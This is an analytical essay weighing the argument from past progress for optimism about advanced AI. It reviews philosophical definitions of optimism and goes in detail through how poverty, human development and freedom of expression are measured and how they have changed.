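# Does past progress in living standards and free expression justify optimism about advanced AI?

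## The argument from past progress, and what it has to show

The progress argument is that human life has improved along with technology, so future technology will probably improve it too. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay asked in *Southey*, an 1830 essay for the *Edinburgh Review*, why people who see "nothing but improvement behind us" should expect "nothing but deterioration before us". The best-known recent books that argue along these lines are Matt Ridley's *The Rational Optimist* (2010), *Factfulness* (2018) by the Swedish physician Hans Rosling and two members of his family, and *Enlightenment Now* (2018) by the psychologist Steven Pinker. The philosopher John Danaher notes in *Techno-Optimism* (2022) that such writers tend to be hopeful about the future as well, though many of them call the gains fragile. The website Human Progress makes the argument more bluntly, saying that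 poverty has fallen enormously over the last century and that "there is no reason why human enrichment should not continue".

Part of the improvement is in material living standards, which cover income, food, health, lifespan, schooling and housing. People also have more ways to express themselves than they had a few generations ago. Freedom of expression is protection from punishment or censorship for what one says, publishes or creates. Individual expression is broader and includes the means, skills and social acceptance without which that protection is of little use.

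Advanced AI means AI that can do most or all of the work people are now paid to do, at similar or lower cost. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence similarly, as systems that can automate most human tasks. This definition requires less than superintelligence does, which usually means AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field.

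In *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025), Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, applies the hopeful reading of history to advanced AI. He asks what people will do in an age of AI and answers, "Anything we want." He argues that machine intelligence would do for mental work what engines did for physical work, letting almost anyone start a company, produce a musical or hire the equivalent of a world-class tutor. Crawford makes this conditional on getting AI right and denies that the good outcome is automatic.

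### Life is good, life has improved, life will improve

Writers on progress often conflate the claims that life is good now, that it has been improving, and that it will keep improving. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

In *The Golden Age of Humanity?*, Pinker and Tupy (2025) answer yes to the title's question, but most of their evidence is comparative. They write that extreme poverty, child mortality and illiteracy are lower than in any previous century. That supports the claim that life is better than it was, but whether life is *good* also depends on how good a life has to be, which data on trends can't settle. Ridley rates the present much lower. In a debate that Human Progress quotes, he told the audience that he and Pinker think the world "a vale of tears" compared with what it could be. Transhumanists, who want to use technology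 to overcome ageing and other limits of the human body, go further, and Danaher observes that they often combine deep gloom about the present with very high hopes for the future. A person can just as coherently think that life is good, that technology made it so, and that the next technology will wreck it.

Critics mostly attack the forecast. Jerome Roos of the London School of Economics has accused the progress writers of believing in an "inexorable march" and so of excusing inaction. Human Progress replies that past gains came from large changes, such as the abolition of slavery and the green revolution in farming, and that its side does not think progress is inexorable. Ridley's forecast holds only "if we do the right things". That qualification answers Roos, but it also means that extending past trends is not enough to support the forecast. Anyone who relies on it has to explain what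 the right things are and why people will keep doing them once AI has changed their circumstances.

### Danaher's template

Danaher sets out what an argument for optimism about technology must contain. Three of the parts come from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who held in 1966 that a rational optimist needs a statement of the facts, a list of values, and a favourable judgement of the facts by those values. Danaher adds a premise about technology. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

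1. Techno-optimism is the correct stance if two things are probable: that the good prevails over the bad, now or in the future, and that technology has a key role in bringing this about.
2. *Facts premise:* the probable present or future facts are such and such.
3. *Values premise:* the agreed criteria for deciding whether the good prevails are such and such.
4. *Evaluation premise:* given those facts and those criteria, the good probably does prevail.
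5. *Technology premise:* technology probably plays a key role in making (4) true.
6. Therefore techno-optimism is the correct stance.

Step 1 follows from Danaher's definition of techno-optimism, so the dispute is over the four labelled premises. For the facts, *Enlightenment Now* cites changes over the past 250 to 300 years in life expectancy, child mortality, poverty, infectious disease, equal rights, democratic government and much else. For the values, it treats improvements in these same areas as worth having. Danaher calls this strategy "pluralistic overwhelm". A critic who cares little about income may still care about child mortality, and would have to reject nearly everything on the list to resist the conclusion altogether. The strategy works well against someone who disputes one value at a time, but less well against a critic who points to something missing from the list, since one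 large loss can outweigh many gains.

The technology premise is defensible only if it credits technology together with the institutions that steered it. Material inventions do not appear by themselves, and people can use them for harm, as with Danaher's example of the nuclear bomb. The progress writers mostly accept this. Pinker credits reason, science and humanism for the inventions, and Ridley gives much of the credit to markets. Danaher argues more generally that a society needs ways to generate ideas, select among them, and turn the chosen ones into working things. Existing institutions select only roughly for human benefit. Markets select for what is profitable, democracies for what the majority prefers, and scientific institutions for what other researchers can replicate and approve.

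### The premise that past causes persist

Danaher's facts premise can include facts about the future, but the historical record alone cannot establish them. Child mortality rates in 1900 and 2020, for example, don't by themselves show what will happen in a world with advanced AI. To support optimism about that world, the progress argument needs another premise, that the causes of past gains will still operate and that nothing new AI brings will outweigh them.

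Danaher, replying to the charge that optimism about the future is irrational, argues in part that a good present can last so long as "society does not deviate too far from the current position". (His own modest optimism rests on what people can do together, not on the trend of past progress.) Most inventions meet that condition easily, but advanced AI may not, because its enthusiasts themselves expect an enormous deviation. Crawford ranks AI with stone tools, farming and engines as the possible basis of a fourth age, and suggests that production might then depend on capital alone, "no longer limited by labor". That would be a large change, since human labour has been an input to every past gain in living standards.

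Crawford offers a partial answer in the same chapter. World output grew by less than a hundredth of a per cent a year in the stone age, by a fraction of a per cent in the agricultural age and by single-digit percentages in the industrial age. On those figures, each change in the basis of production brought faster growth, and another change might do so again. But the pattern rests on only two transitions, and the figures measure total output. They don't show whether that output would reach people whose labour nobody needs.

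The optimist can give a more general reply. Steam power, vaccines and electricity had little in common, yet the gains continued as one gave way to the next, so perhaps they had a broader cause, such as people's habit of solving the problems in front of them. Ridley argues along these lines in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2020). He takes up Macaulay's remark that earlier generations also thought they had seen their best days, and adds that pessimists in every generation since have believed themselves at a turning point. This is a fair warning against treating one's own decade as special, though Macaulay conceded that nobody can absolutely prove such people wrong. The habit of solving problems also sustained progress over a period in which people did the solving and survived their mistakes, two conditions that advanced AI might change.

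Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on AI into three doctrines, which differ largely over this premise. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over some or most human tasks, but the economy and the international order remain recognisable, so many of the causes of past progress could continue to operate. Under the "dominance" doctrine, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the "extinction" doctrine, people lose control of superintelligent systems. Someone who holds either of the last two views can accept all the evidence of past progress and still not be persuaded to be optimistic about AI.

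Some evidence suggests that public disputes about AI do divide at this point. Koçak, Puranam and Truong's *Why They Disagree* (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI between 2018 and early 2026 into premises, then compared optimists' reasoning with pessimists'. It looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two sides settled the others. On jobs, 48 per cent of the root disagreements concerned forecasts and 38 per cent concerned causes. Fewer than 8 per cent concerned present facts, although such facts made up about a third of the premises. The optimists relied on precedent, arguing that automation had moved people into better work before and that new jobs had made up for lost ones. Some pessimists answered that AI automates thinking itself, so new jobs will not make up for lost ones this time. Koçak and colleagues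 call this a split between continuity and rupture.

The pattern was similar but weaker for existential risk, where causes and forecasts together made up two-thirds of the root disagreements. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, objected that an existential risk allows no second chance. Both could accept the same history of countermeasures and still disagree about whether it applies. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and language models did the classifying, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. If the finding is even roughly right, better statistics about the past would not settle much of the argument.

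### What counts as optimism

Even if the premise about causes holds well enough to make a good outcome likely, whether that is enough for optimism depends on what "optimism" means. Philosophers have defended different definitions.

Danaher defines optimism as the view that the good prevails over the bad. He rejects the simpler idea that an optimist is someone who expects things to get better. Someone who thinks the world is mostly bad, and expects no change except that everyone will get one extra ice cream a week, expects an improvement but is hardly an optimist. The definition could require a *substantial* improvement instead, but Danaher sees no non-arbitrary way to set the threshold, except at the point where good begins to outweigh bad.

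In a 2022 reply to Danaher, the philosopher Peter Königs argued that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, whatever they think of the overall balance of good and evil. When we decide whether to press on with a technology, regulate it or stop it, how much better or worse it would make the world matters more than how good the world is overall. Königs also thought it too crude to define optimism simply as a belief in improvement, because that ignores risk. On his refined version, an optimist about a technology believes that, given its possible outcomes and their probabilities, we should prefer its arrival to the status quo.

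Königs's test case is a technology with about an 80 per cent chance of a net benefit and about a 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction.

Under Danaher's definition the case is incomplete, because it doesn't specify how good life is to begin with. If life is already good on balance, or if the benefit would make it so, there is an 80 per cent chance that the good will prevail. That counts as optimism, since the definition requires only that the good *probably* prevail. It also counts as optimism on the simple improvement view, whatever the starting level, because the technology will probably make things better. Both conclusions would stay the same if the risk of extinction rose from 20 to 40 per cent, which is strange for a definition meant to guide anyone's attitude to AI.

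On the refined view, someone who accepts these odds is a pessimist, even if they think a good result is four times as likely as a bad one. Königs takes this to be obvious, since anyone who recommended AI because it had "only" a 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation would seem to be making a cynical joke.

The verdict is probably right, but it does not follow from the odds alone. Let *B* be the value of the benefit and *L* the value of everything that humanity has and would otherwise go on to have, which extinction would destroy. Both are measured against a world without the technology. The expected change in value is 0.8*B* − 0.2*L*, which is positive only if *B* is greater than a quarter of *L*. Cheaper services would not be worth that much. An end to most disease, with wealth for every later generation, might be, at least to someone who judges only by expected value. Someone who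 would refuse the gamble even then needs a further principle, for example that nobody may stake everyone's life on an improvement, however large. Königs leaves open how small the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI would have to be before people should welcome it. At a risk of 1 per cent, the same calculation requires a benefit of only about a hundredth of *L*.

Odds like those in the test case now appear in public debate. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity between one in five and one in three. At one in three, the benefit would have to exceed half of *L*. Pinker does not accept these odds. In September, after Alexander had challenged him to a public debate, Pinker (2026) called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*.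 Alexander (2026) replied in October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that Pinker's public writing on the subject was dishonourable.

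## Living standards: how they are measured and what has changed

The argument from past progress starts from a historical record, and living standards are the best-documented part of it. Every common measure shows that people today are, on average, much better off materially than people were two centuries ago. There is more room for dispute about how poor the world used to be and when most of the gains came, and the newest figures show that some of the gains have slowed greatly.

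### Income per person

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Statisticians divide it by the population, remove inflation, and convert currencies at purchasing power parities. These are exchange rates at which a dollar buys the same amount of goods in every country, and economists calculate them by comparing the prices of a common basket of goods across countries.

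Jutta Bolt and Jan Luiten van Zanden of the Maddison Project, which reconstructs historical national accounts, estimate that world GDP per person rose about fourteenfold, from roughly 1,100 dollars in 1820 to 15,000 dollars in 2018, in 2011 prices. According to the World Bank, it has nearly doubled since 1990, to roughly 20,000 dollars in 2021 prices.

The early figures are rough, and comparing distant years is hard anyway, because no amount of money could buy an antibiotic in 1820. GDP also leaves out most unpaid work. If a parent takes a job and pays someone else to look after the children, measured output rises by both wages, even though someone was already looking after them. The most important weakness for a question about advanced AI is that GDP per person is an average. If ten people each earn 10 dollars and one of them starts to earn 110, average income doubles, but the other nine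 gain nothing.

### Deaths and length of life

Child mortality is the share of newborns who die before the age of five. Where governments don't register every birth and death, researchers ask mothers in household surveys about the children they have had. Researchers can compare child mortality across countries without exchange rates or price indices, which makes it one of the most trustworthy measures of progress. Historical estimates suggest that more than 40 per cent of children died before five at the start of the nineteenth century. The United Nations estimates that the share was about 9 per cent in 1990 and just under 4 per cent in 2023, when nearly five million children still died.

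Life expectancy at birth is the average age newborns would reach if that year's death rates stayed the same throughout their lives. It summarizes one year's death rates and is not a forecast. World life expectancy was about 30 years in the early nineteenth century, 46 in 1950 and 73 in 2023. It fell by well over a year between 2019 and 2021 because the calculation applies pandemic death rates to a whole lifetime. It then recovered.

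Early deaths weigh heavily in this average. Suppose that 40 per cent of people die at age one and everyone else dies at 50. Life expectancy is then about 30, though nobody dies at that age. Cutting the early deaths to 4 per cent raises it to 48, even though adults still die at 50. Adults do live longer now, but much of the rise in life expectancy since 1820 came from more children surviving. Life expectancy also does not measure how healthy or pleasant the extra years are.

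### The extreme poverty line

The World Bank measures how many people lack the basics by counting those in extreme poverty. Since June 2025 this has meant living on less than 3 dollars a day in 2021 prices, adjusted for differences in living costs. To set this line, the Bank converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into dollars of equal purchasing power and took the median, according to its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025). The median was Burkina Faso's line of 3.04 dollars, which the Bank rounded to 3.00. The Bank had set the previous line, 2.15 dollars in 2017 prices, in the same way. The original dollar-a-day line of 1990 was based on the national lines of six very poor countries.

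The new poverty line is about 40 per cent higher than the old one, only partly because of price changes. It also rose because low-income countries had improved their household surveys, which then recorded more of what families consume, and governments set higher national poverty lines to match.

Small changes in a questionnaire can move millions of people across the poverty line. India used to ask households what they had consumed over the past 30 days. Its newer survey asks about the past 7 days for perishable food, the past year for a few rare purchases and 30 days for the rest, and it records more consumption. On the newer basis, the World Bank puts extreme poverty in India at 16.2 per cent in 2011–12 and 2.3 per cent in 2022–23. Together, the new prices, poverty line and surveys raised the estimated number of people in extreme poverty worldwide in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million,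 even though the estimate for South Asia fell by 45 million.

The revision also made past progress look faster. It added 6 percentage points to the poverty rate for 1990 but only 1.5 points to the rate for 2022, so the estimated number of people who escaped extreme poverty between those years rose from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion.

Three dollars a day is a very low poverty line, and the trend is different at higher ones. The World Bank also publishes a line of 8.30 dollars a day, typical of upper-middle-income countries. About 3.7 billion people lived below it in 1990 and about 3.8 billion in 2022. Because world population grew from 5.3 billion to 8 billion, the share below the line fell from about 70 per cent to a little under half.

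### How poor was the world in 1820?

Household surveys cover enough of the world to support a global count of people in poverty only from about 1981. For earlier years, *Inequality Among World Citizens* (2002), by François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson, combines estimates of GDP per person with historical evidence on inequality to estimate how income was distributed. It estimates that 84 per cent of the world's population lived on less than a dollar a day in 1820.

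The anthropologist Jason Hickel attacked estimates of this kind in a 2019 *Guardian* article, after Bill Gates had shared a chart based on them. He argued that GDP figures for the colonial era cannot show what happened to people's livelihoods. A family driven off common land and into a mine might earn more money but eat less, because it had lost the food, fuel and grazing the land had provided. He also thought the World Bank's poverty line was far too low, and pointed out that the number of people living on less than $7.40 a day had risen since 1981.

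Pinker replied that the whole distribution of income has shifted upwards, so the trend is the same wherever the poverty line is set. This is true of the share of people below the line, and the World Bank's figures for the $8.30 line support it, but it is not true of the number of people. Our World in Data's *Extreme poverty* explains that researchers try to value the food people grow or gather for themselves, in both modern surveys and historical work, which answers the charge that they count only cash. It is more doubtful whether they can correctly value common forest or pasture that people lost two centuries ago.

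In *Absolute Poverty* (2017), the economic historian Robert Allen proposed a method that avoids some of these problems by calculating the cost of basic needs separately for each place and time. The researcher finds the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements at local prices, then adds the cost of clothing, housing and fuel, with more fuel for cold climates. People count as extremely poor if they can't afford that bundle. The method doesn't depend on purchasing power parities, which reflect the prices of many goods that very poor people never buy.

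Michail Moatsos, another economic historian, applied this approach to the whole world in 2021, filling gaps in the data with imputed values. According to Our World in Data, Moatsos found that three-quarters of people were extremely poor in 1820. The share took 136 years to fall below half. It then halved by 2001, and halved again in only 13 years, by 2014.

Dylan Sullivan and Hickel also used the cost of a subsistence basket in *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (2023), but reached a much less favourable view of the early period. They compared that cost with the wages of unskilled urban labourers in Europe, Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and China since the sixteenth century, and looked at evidence on height and mortality. They found that labourers could normally keep a family of four above the poverty line by working 250 days a year, except in times of famine, war or dispossession.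 In their account, conditions got worse as each region was drawn into the capitalist world economy. They argue that lasting improvement began only in the 1880s in north-western Europe and around the middle of the twentieth century elsewhere, largely because of socialist and anti-colonial movements.

However, wages are an unreliable measure of living standards when most people are peasants. In 1820, most people did not live in cities or work for a daily wage, and a labourer who could have supported a family on 250 days' work may not have found that much. A subsistence basket also contains no medicine. Even if Sullivan and Hickel are right about wages, a family that counted as above the poverty line could still expect one or two of its children to die.

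The choice of method also affects estimates of recent poverty. In *Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China* (2023), Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel used basic-needs data and found that extreme poverty in China averaged 5.6 per cent between 1981 and 1990, whereas the World Bank's figure for 1981 was 88 per cent. They attribute the gap to the low prices at which the Chinese state then supplied food and housing. When market reforms raised those prices in the 1990s, the basic-needs rate rose to a peak of 68 per cent before falling. China accounts for a large part of the worldwide decline since 1990, so this is a serious disagreement about when the decline happened and what role market reform played.

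Some conclusions hold under every method. Far fewer children die, and people live far longer, than in 1820. A smaller share of humanity is extremely poor than at any time between 1800 and 1950, on both the dollar-a-day and the worldwide basic-needs estimates. Outside the early industrial countries, most of the improvement came after about 1950, so for most of the world's people the record of progress is closer to 75 years long than 200. The methods disagree on the level of poverty in 1820 and on whether the nineteenth century brought progress for most people. They also cannot settle who deserves credit for the gains. If Sullivan and Hickel are right about that, the gains depended on ordinary people having political power, which better technology doesn't guarantee.

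### From 2.3 billion to about 800 million

The number of people in extreme poverty fell from 2.3 billion in 1990 to 831 million in 2025, according to the economist Max Roser's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (Our World in Data, 2025). That is an average fall of about 115,000 people a day. Most of the decline took place in Asia. More than two-thirds of people in China and Indonesia were extremely poor in 1990, and in both countries the share is now below 10 per cent.

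A footnote to the same article uses 808 million for 2025, which is 23 million lower than Roser's other figure, probably because it was calculated from the June edition of the World Bank's data and never updated. The article's projections use the September 2025 edition, which raised the count for 2024 by about 22 million people. The World Bank (2025) attributed the increase to new survey data, most importantly from Nigeria, and a new way of estimating poverty in countries without surveys.

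In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) raised its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2024 by another 8 million, to 847 million, mainly because of a new survey in Pakistan. Given such revisions, errors of 20 or 30 million are clearly possible. They are small compared with a fall of about 1.5 billion, but about as large as the changes that now take place in a year or two. The Bank projects that 10.0 per cent of the world's people will be extremely poor in 2026, down from 10.4 per cent in 2024.

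### Why projections show the fall ending

On current trends, Our World in Data expects the number of extremely poor people to fall only slightly, to 793 million in 2030, and then to rise. World Bank researchers make such projections by taking each country's latest survey of incomes or consumption and adjusting everyone's income in line with growth in GDP per person, assuming that inequality stays the same. They use official growth forecasts up to 2030 and each country's average growth between 2015 and 2024 after that, according to Our World in Data's *Total population living in extreme poverty by world region* (2025).

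The projections show this result even though the world economy as a whole keeps growing. Extreme poverty fell quickly after 1990 because most of the poorest people lived in economies that were about to grow quickly. Few people in those economies are still extremely poor, so they can add little to any further decline. Most of the people who remain in extreme poverty live in economies that have hardly grown for a long time.

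Madagascar is an extreme case. Its GDP per person is about the same today as in 1950, so the number of poor people has grown with the population. Around three-quarters of its people were extremely poor even by the old line of $2.15 a day. Our World in Data puts the country's average income, in the same older prices, at $1.60 a day, so if Madagascar divided its income equally, everyone there would be extremely poor. Ending extreme poverty there would require economic growth or money from abroad.

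The World Bank economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler (2026) estimates in *Past, Present, and Future* that about 60 per cent of the world was extremely poor in 1950 and about 10 per cent is now. Mahler projects that if every country continues on its present path, the rate will rise back to around 15 per cent by 2050, adding more than 600 million poor people. The figures for the early decades are uncertain because Mahler had to infer poverty from economic growth where surveys were missing.

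Between 1980 and 2019, about 85 to 95 per cent of the world's extremely poor people lived in countries that had reduced poverty over the preceding decade. Now more than half live in countries where poverty has risen. About half of all extremely poor people live in eight countries. Over the past ten years, India has reduced poverty substantially, and the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania have reduced it modestly, while it has increased in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan.

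Population growth makes it harder to reduce poverty. In countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, the population is growing by nearly 2.5 per cent a year, five times as fast as elsewhere. At that pace, a country where half the people are poor would have to cut its poverty rate to 27 per cent within 25 years just to keep the number of poor people from rising.

These projections assume that nothing changes, and Roser stresses that many countries have broken out of stagnation before. An optimist about AI could reasonably hope that it will help more of them do so, but Mahler's account of why countries are stuck gives some reason for caution. Of the 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10 per cent by 2050, 33 suffer from armed conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. AI might help a finance ministry manage its debts by making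 expertise cheaper, but it is harder to see how it would end a civil war.

The progress argument depends on which trend one extends. Extending the world total since 1990 suggests that extreme poverty will soon disappear, but projecting from each country's own recent growth, using the same data, suggests that it will start to increase. The second method is better because growth in China does little for people in Madagascar.

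### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one score between 0 and 1. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990. The current formula, as given in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), first turns each component into an index:

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

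The minimum and maximum are fixed. Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, the schooling that a child can expect from 0 to 18 years, and the average schooling of adults from 0 to 15 years. Income per person runs from 100 to 75,000 dollars and enters as a logarithm, on the reasoning that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. UNDP averages the two schooling indices into a single education index. The HDI is then the geometric mean of the three results:

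HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

India, for example, has just crossed the 0.700 threshold for "high human development". Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) lists India's figures for 2025.

| Component | India, 2025 | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 72.5 years | (72.5 − 20) / 65 | 0.808 |
| Expected schooling | 13 years | 13 / 18 | 0.722 |
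| Average adult schooling | 7.3 years | 7.3 / 15 | 0.487 |
| Income per person | 10,332 dollars | (ln 10,332 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) | 0.701 |

The education index is the average of 0.722 and 0.487, which is 0.604. The HDI is therefore (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3), or 0.699. UNDP's published value is 0.700, and rounding in the inputs is enough to explain the difference. India's HDI was 0.436 in 1990. The news agency IANS reports in *India's entry into high human development category* (2026) that India's life expectancy has since risen by 13.9 years and the schooling a child can expect by 5.6 years.

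The HDI formula contains value judgements. Doubling India's income would raise its HDI from 0.699 to 0.733, and so would adding nearly eight years to its life expectancy, but the data don't show that these changes are equally good. The formula also ignores income above 75,000 dollars per person, so if AI made Norway or Singapore ten times richer, the income part of their scores would not change. The HDI uses national averages, but UNDP also publishes a version that lowers scores for inequality. This adjustment reduces India's score by 30 per cent, to 0.490.

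UNDP calculates world HDI by applying the formula to averages weighted by each country's population. World HDI has grown by an average of 0.66 per cent a year since 1990, but growth has slowed sharply. UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* (May 2025) announced the smallest projected rise since 1990, excluding the crisis years 2020 and 2021. The gap between the countries with the lowest and highest scores had widened for the fourth year in a row. Achim Steiner, then head of UNDP, warned that the goal of a "very high" world score by 2030 could be delayed by decades if such slow progress became normal.

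The results were worse in UNDP's next report, *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December. The world score rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. UNDP now expects the world to reach the "very high" level, which begins at 0.800, around 2060. In its press release, *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, UNDP adds that every developing region is still below the path it was on before 2020. It also reports that the number of people in multidimensional poverty, which counts deprivations such as poor nutrition and lack of clean water, has risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010.

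The 2060 date is less certain than the slowdown itself. *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700* (Bhagatkar, 2026) quotes UNDP's world score as 0.763 for 2024 and 0.764 for 2025. At 0.001 a year, the score would take another 36 years to reach 0.800, but at 0.002 a year it would take 18. UNDP also revises past scores, and it has raised India's 2023 score from 0.685 to 0.692, a correction seven times as large as the world's gain in 2025. A later revision could easily move the 2060 date by a decade or more. Restoring the pre-pandemic pace of progress would take a much larger revision, and one that raised scores for later years more than for earlier ones.

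## Freedom of expression: how it is measured and what has changed

The Human Development Index does not measure freedom, and China has made progress against poverty but is among the countries with the lowest scores for democracy. So the claim that people can express themselves more freely than their grandparents needs separate evidence. This is harder to collect than figures on income or child deaths because, for example, nobody can count the articles that editors decided not to print. The main data come from experts' judgements, and political scientists disagree about how far to trust them.

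### How V-Dem turns judgements into scores

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, typically gathers ratings from five experts for each country and year, out of a pool of more than 4,000. Most are scholars or professionals who live in the country they rate or are citizens of it. They answer narrow questions rather than rating "democracy" as a whole. Many of the questions use a scale from 0 to 4, with a description of each step. On freedom from political killings, for example, a 2 means such killings happen occasionally, and a 4 means there are none.

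The steps leave room for interpretation. One expert's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly", as Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) put it in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*. The project therefore uses a statistical model in which each expert has personal standards. Let *z* be the true level of some freedom in a country in a given year. An expert perceives *z* with an error of typical size *s*, and gives the rating *k* if the perceived value lies between two personal thresholds, *t*ₖ₋₁ and *t*ₖ. The probability of that rating is

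P(rating = k) = F((tₖ − z) / s) − F((tₖ₋₁ − z) / s)

where F(x) is the probability that an error, measured in units of its typical size, is below x.

Suppose that *z* is 0.5 and that two experts estimate it with normally distributed errors of typical size 0.5. The lenient expert gives at least a 3 when their estimate is above 0.2, while the strict expert requires 0.8. The lenient expert then has a 73 per cent chance of giving the country at least a 3, and the strict expert has a 27 per cent chance. If the strict expert left the project, a plain average of the ratings would probably rise even if nothing in the country had changed.

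V-Dem's model uses the ratings to estimate the true levels, the thresholds and the typical errors together. If every expert rated only one country, there would be no way to tell whether a low rating reflected a strict expert or a repressive government. So some experts also rate other countries, and some rate invented cases described to all of them in the same words. The model gives less weight to experts whose ratings look unreliable. It produces a best estimate and a range that has a 68 per cent probability of containing the true value.

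V-Dem warns in its codebook that even with this correction, scores can shift when experts leave, and it advises against using any score based on three or fewer ratings.

The freedom of expression index combines nine expert-rated indicators. Six concern the media: government censorship, harassment of journalists, self-censorship, political bias, how far print and broadcast outlets criticise the government, and how wide a range of views they carry. Two cover the freedom of men and of women to discuss politics at home and in public, and the ninth covers academic and cultural expression. Factor analysis, a statistical method, turns what the nine have in common into a score between 0 and 1. The index measures how well expression is protected, so a country's score does not depend on whether its people can read, own a phone or get online.

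The expression index is also one of five parts of V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, along with freedom of association, clean elections, the right to vote and whether voters choose the government. The Liberal Democracy Index adds measures of courts, legislatures and the rule of law. V-Dem's headlines about "democracy" usually refer to this broader index, so they cover much more than expression.

### Freedom House's checklist

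Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, uses a simpler method in its annual survey *Freedom in the World*. Its analysts propose a score from 0 to 4 for each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, then discuss the scores with advisers until they agree. The agreed scores add up to a total out of 100. One question is whether the media are free and independent, and another is whether people can speak about politics without fear of surveillance or punishment.

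A reader can see exactly which Freedom House questions a country lost points on, which is difficult with V-Dem's index. But the agreed score hides any disagreement among the analysts, whereas V-Dem publishes the individual ratings and a margin of error. Adding up the points also treats every question as equally important, so a country that jailed all its journalists could make up for the lost points on other questions. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues repeat an older criticism that Freedom House has no clear concept of what it is measuring and counts some things twice. They work on V-Dem, a rival measure, but the criticism is fair with respect to how the points are added up.

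### The average country and the average person

Any set of scores can be averaged across the world in two ways. A country average counts every country equally, while a population-weighted average counts each country in proportion to its population. The two averages can move in opposite directions, as in this invented world of three countries.

| Country | Population | Score before | Score after |
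|---|---|---|---|
| Large country | 80 million | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| First small country | 10 million | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Second small country | 10 million | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| *Country average* | | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| *Population-weighted average* | | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Freedom of expression has grown in two out of three countries, and the average country has more of it than before. But four out of five people have lost some of this freedom, and the average person has less of it than before.

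*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), finds that the level of democracy in the average country in East Asia and the Pacific has stayed roughly the same since the mid-2000s, helped by gains in small states such as Fiji and Timor-Leste. For the average person in the region, it has fallen back to its 1998 level because of losses in much larger countries such as Indonesia and the Philippines.

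The population-weighted average is better for judging whether people's lives have improved, and Nord and colleagues prefer it for a similar reason. But it depends heavily on the scores of a few populous countries, so if V-Dem's experts are wrong about India or China, the figure for the average person is wrong too. Country averages are more useful for judging how often free institutions survive, because each country counts as one case.

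### The rise to the early 2000s and the decline since

Freedom spread widely in the last quarter of the twentieth century. V-Dem counts 36 democracies in 1975 and 95 at the peak in 2016. Between 1990 and 2000, freedom of expression improved substantially in 52 countries and worsened in only five. But there were large reversals in the 1930s and again after 1960, so even before the present decline, progress in freedom was less steady than the fall in child mortality.

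Nord and colleagues report that the pattern has since reversed. Between 2015 and 2025, freedom of expression worsened in 44 countries and improved in 11, the worst result of any aspect of democracy they examined. Government censorship of the media grew in 44 countries, academic and cultural expression became less free in 41, and journalists censored themselves more in 39, including the United Kingdom and the United States.

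A change counts only if it is at least 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1 and the ranges around the two scores don't overlap. The second condition is fairly lenient with V-Dem's usual 68 per cent ranges. If the errors in the two scores were independent and equally large, an unchanged country would meet it about one time in six. Chance errors should produce about as many false gains as false losses, so they cannot explain 44 against 11, but a bias that most of the experts shared could.

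Liberal democracy as a whole has followed a similar course. For the average person, it peaked in 2003 at 0.39 on V-Dem's scale and has since fallen by 30 per cent, to about its 1978 level. For the average country, it peaked in 2012 and has fallen by 10 per cent, to its 1995 level. By V-Dem's count, 74 per cent of the world's people now live in autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005.

V-Dem now counts 87 democracies, far more than there were in 1978, and much of eastern Europe and Latin America is freer than it was then. The average person's score has still returned to its 1978 level, largely because of a few very populous countries. In South and Central Asia, where India dominates the average, the score is back to its level of 1976, when India's government had suspended civil liberties and was censoring the press under a state of emergency.

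The United States has also pulled the average down. It fell from 20th to 51st place in V-Dem's ranking within a year, and its liberal democracy score dropped by 24 per cent (V-Dem, 2026). V-Dem rates elections only in years when they take place, so none of this drop reflects the quality of American elections. The country's freedom of expression score is at its lowest in 60 years.

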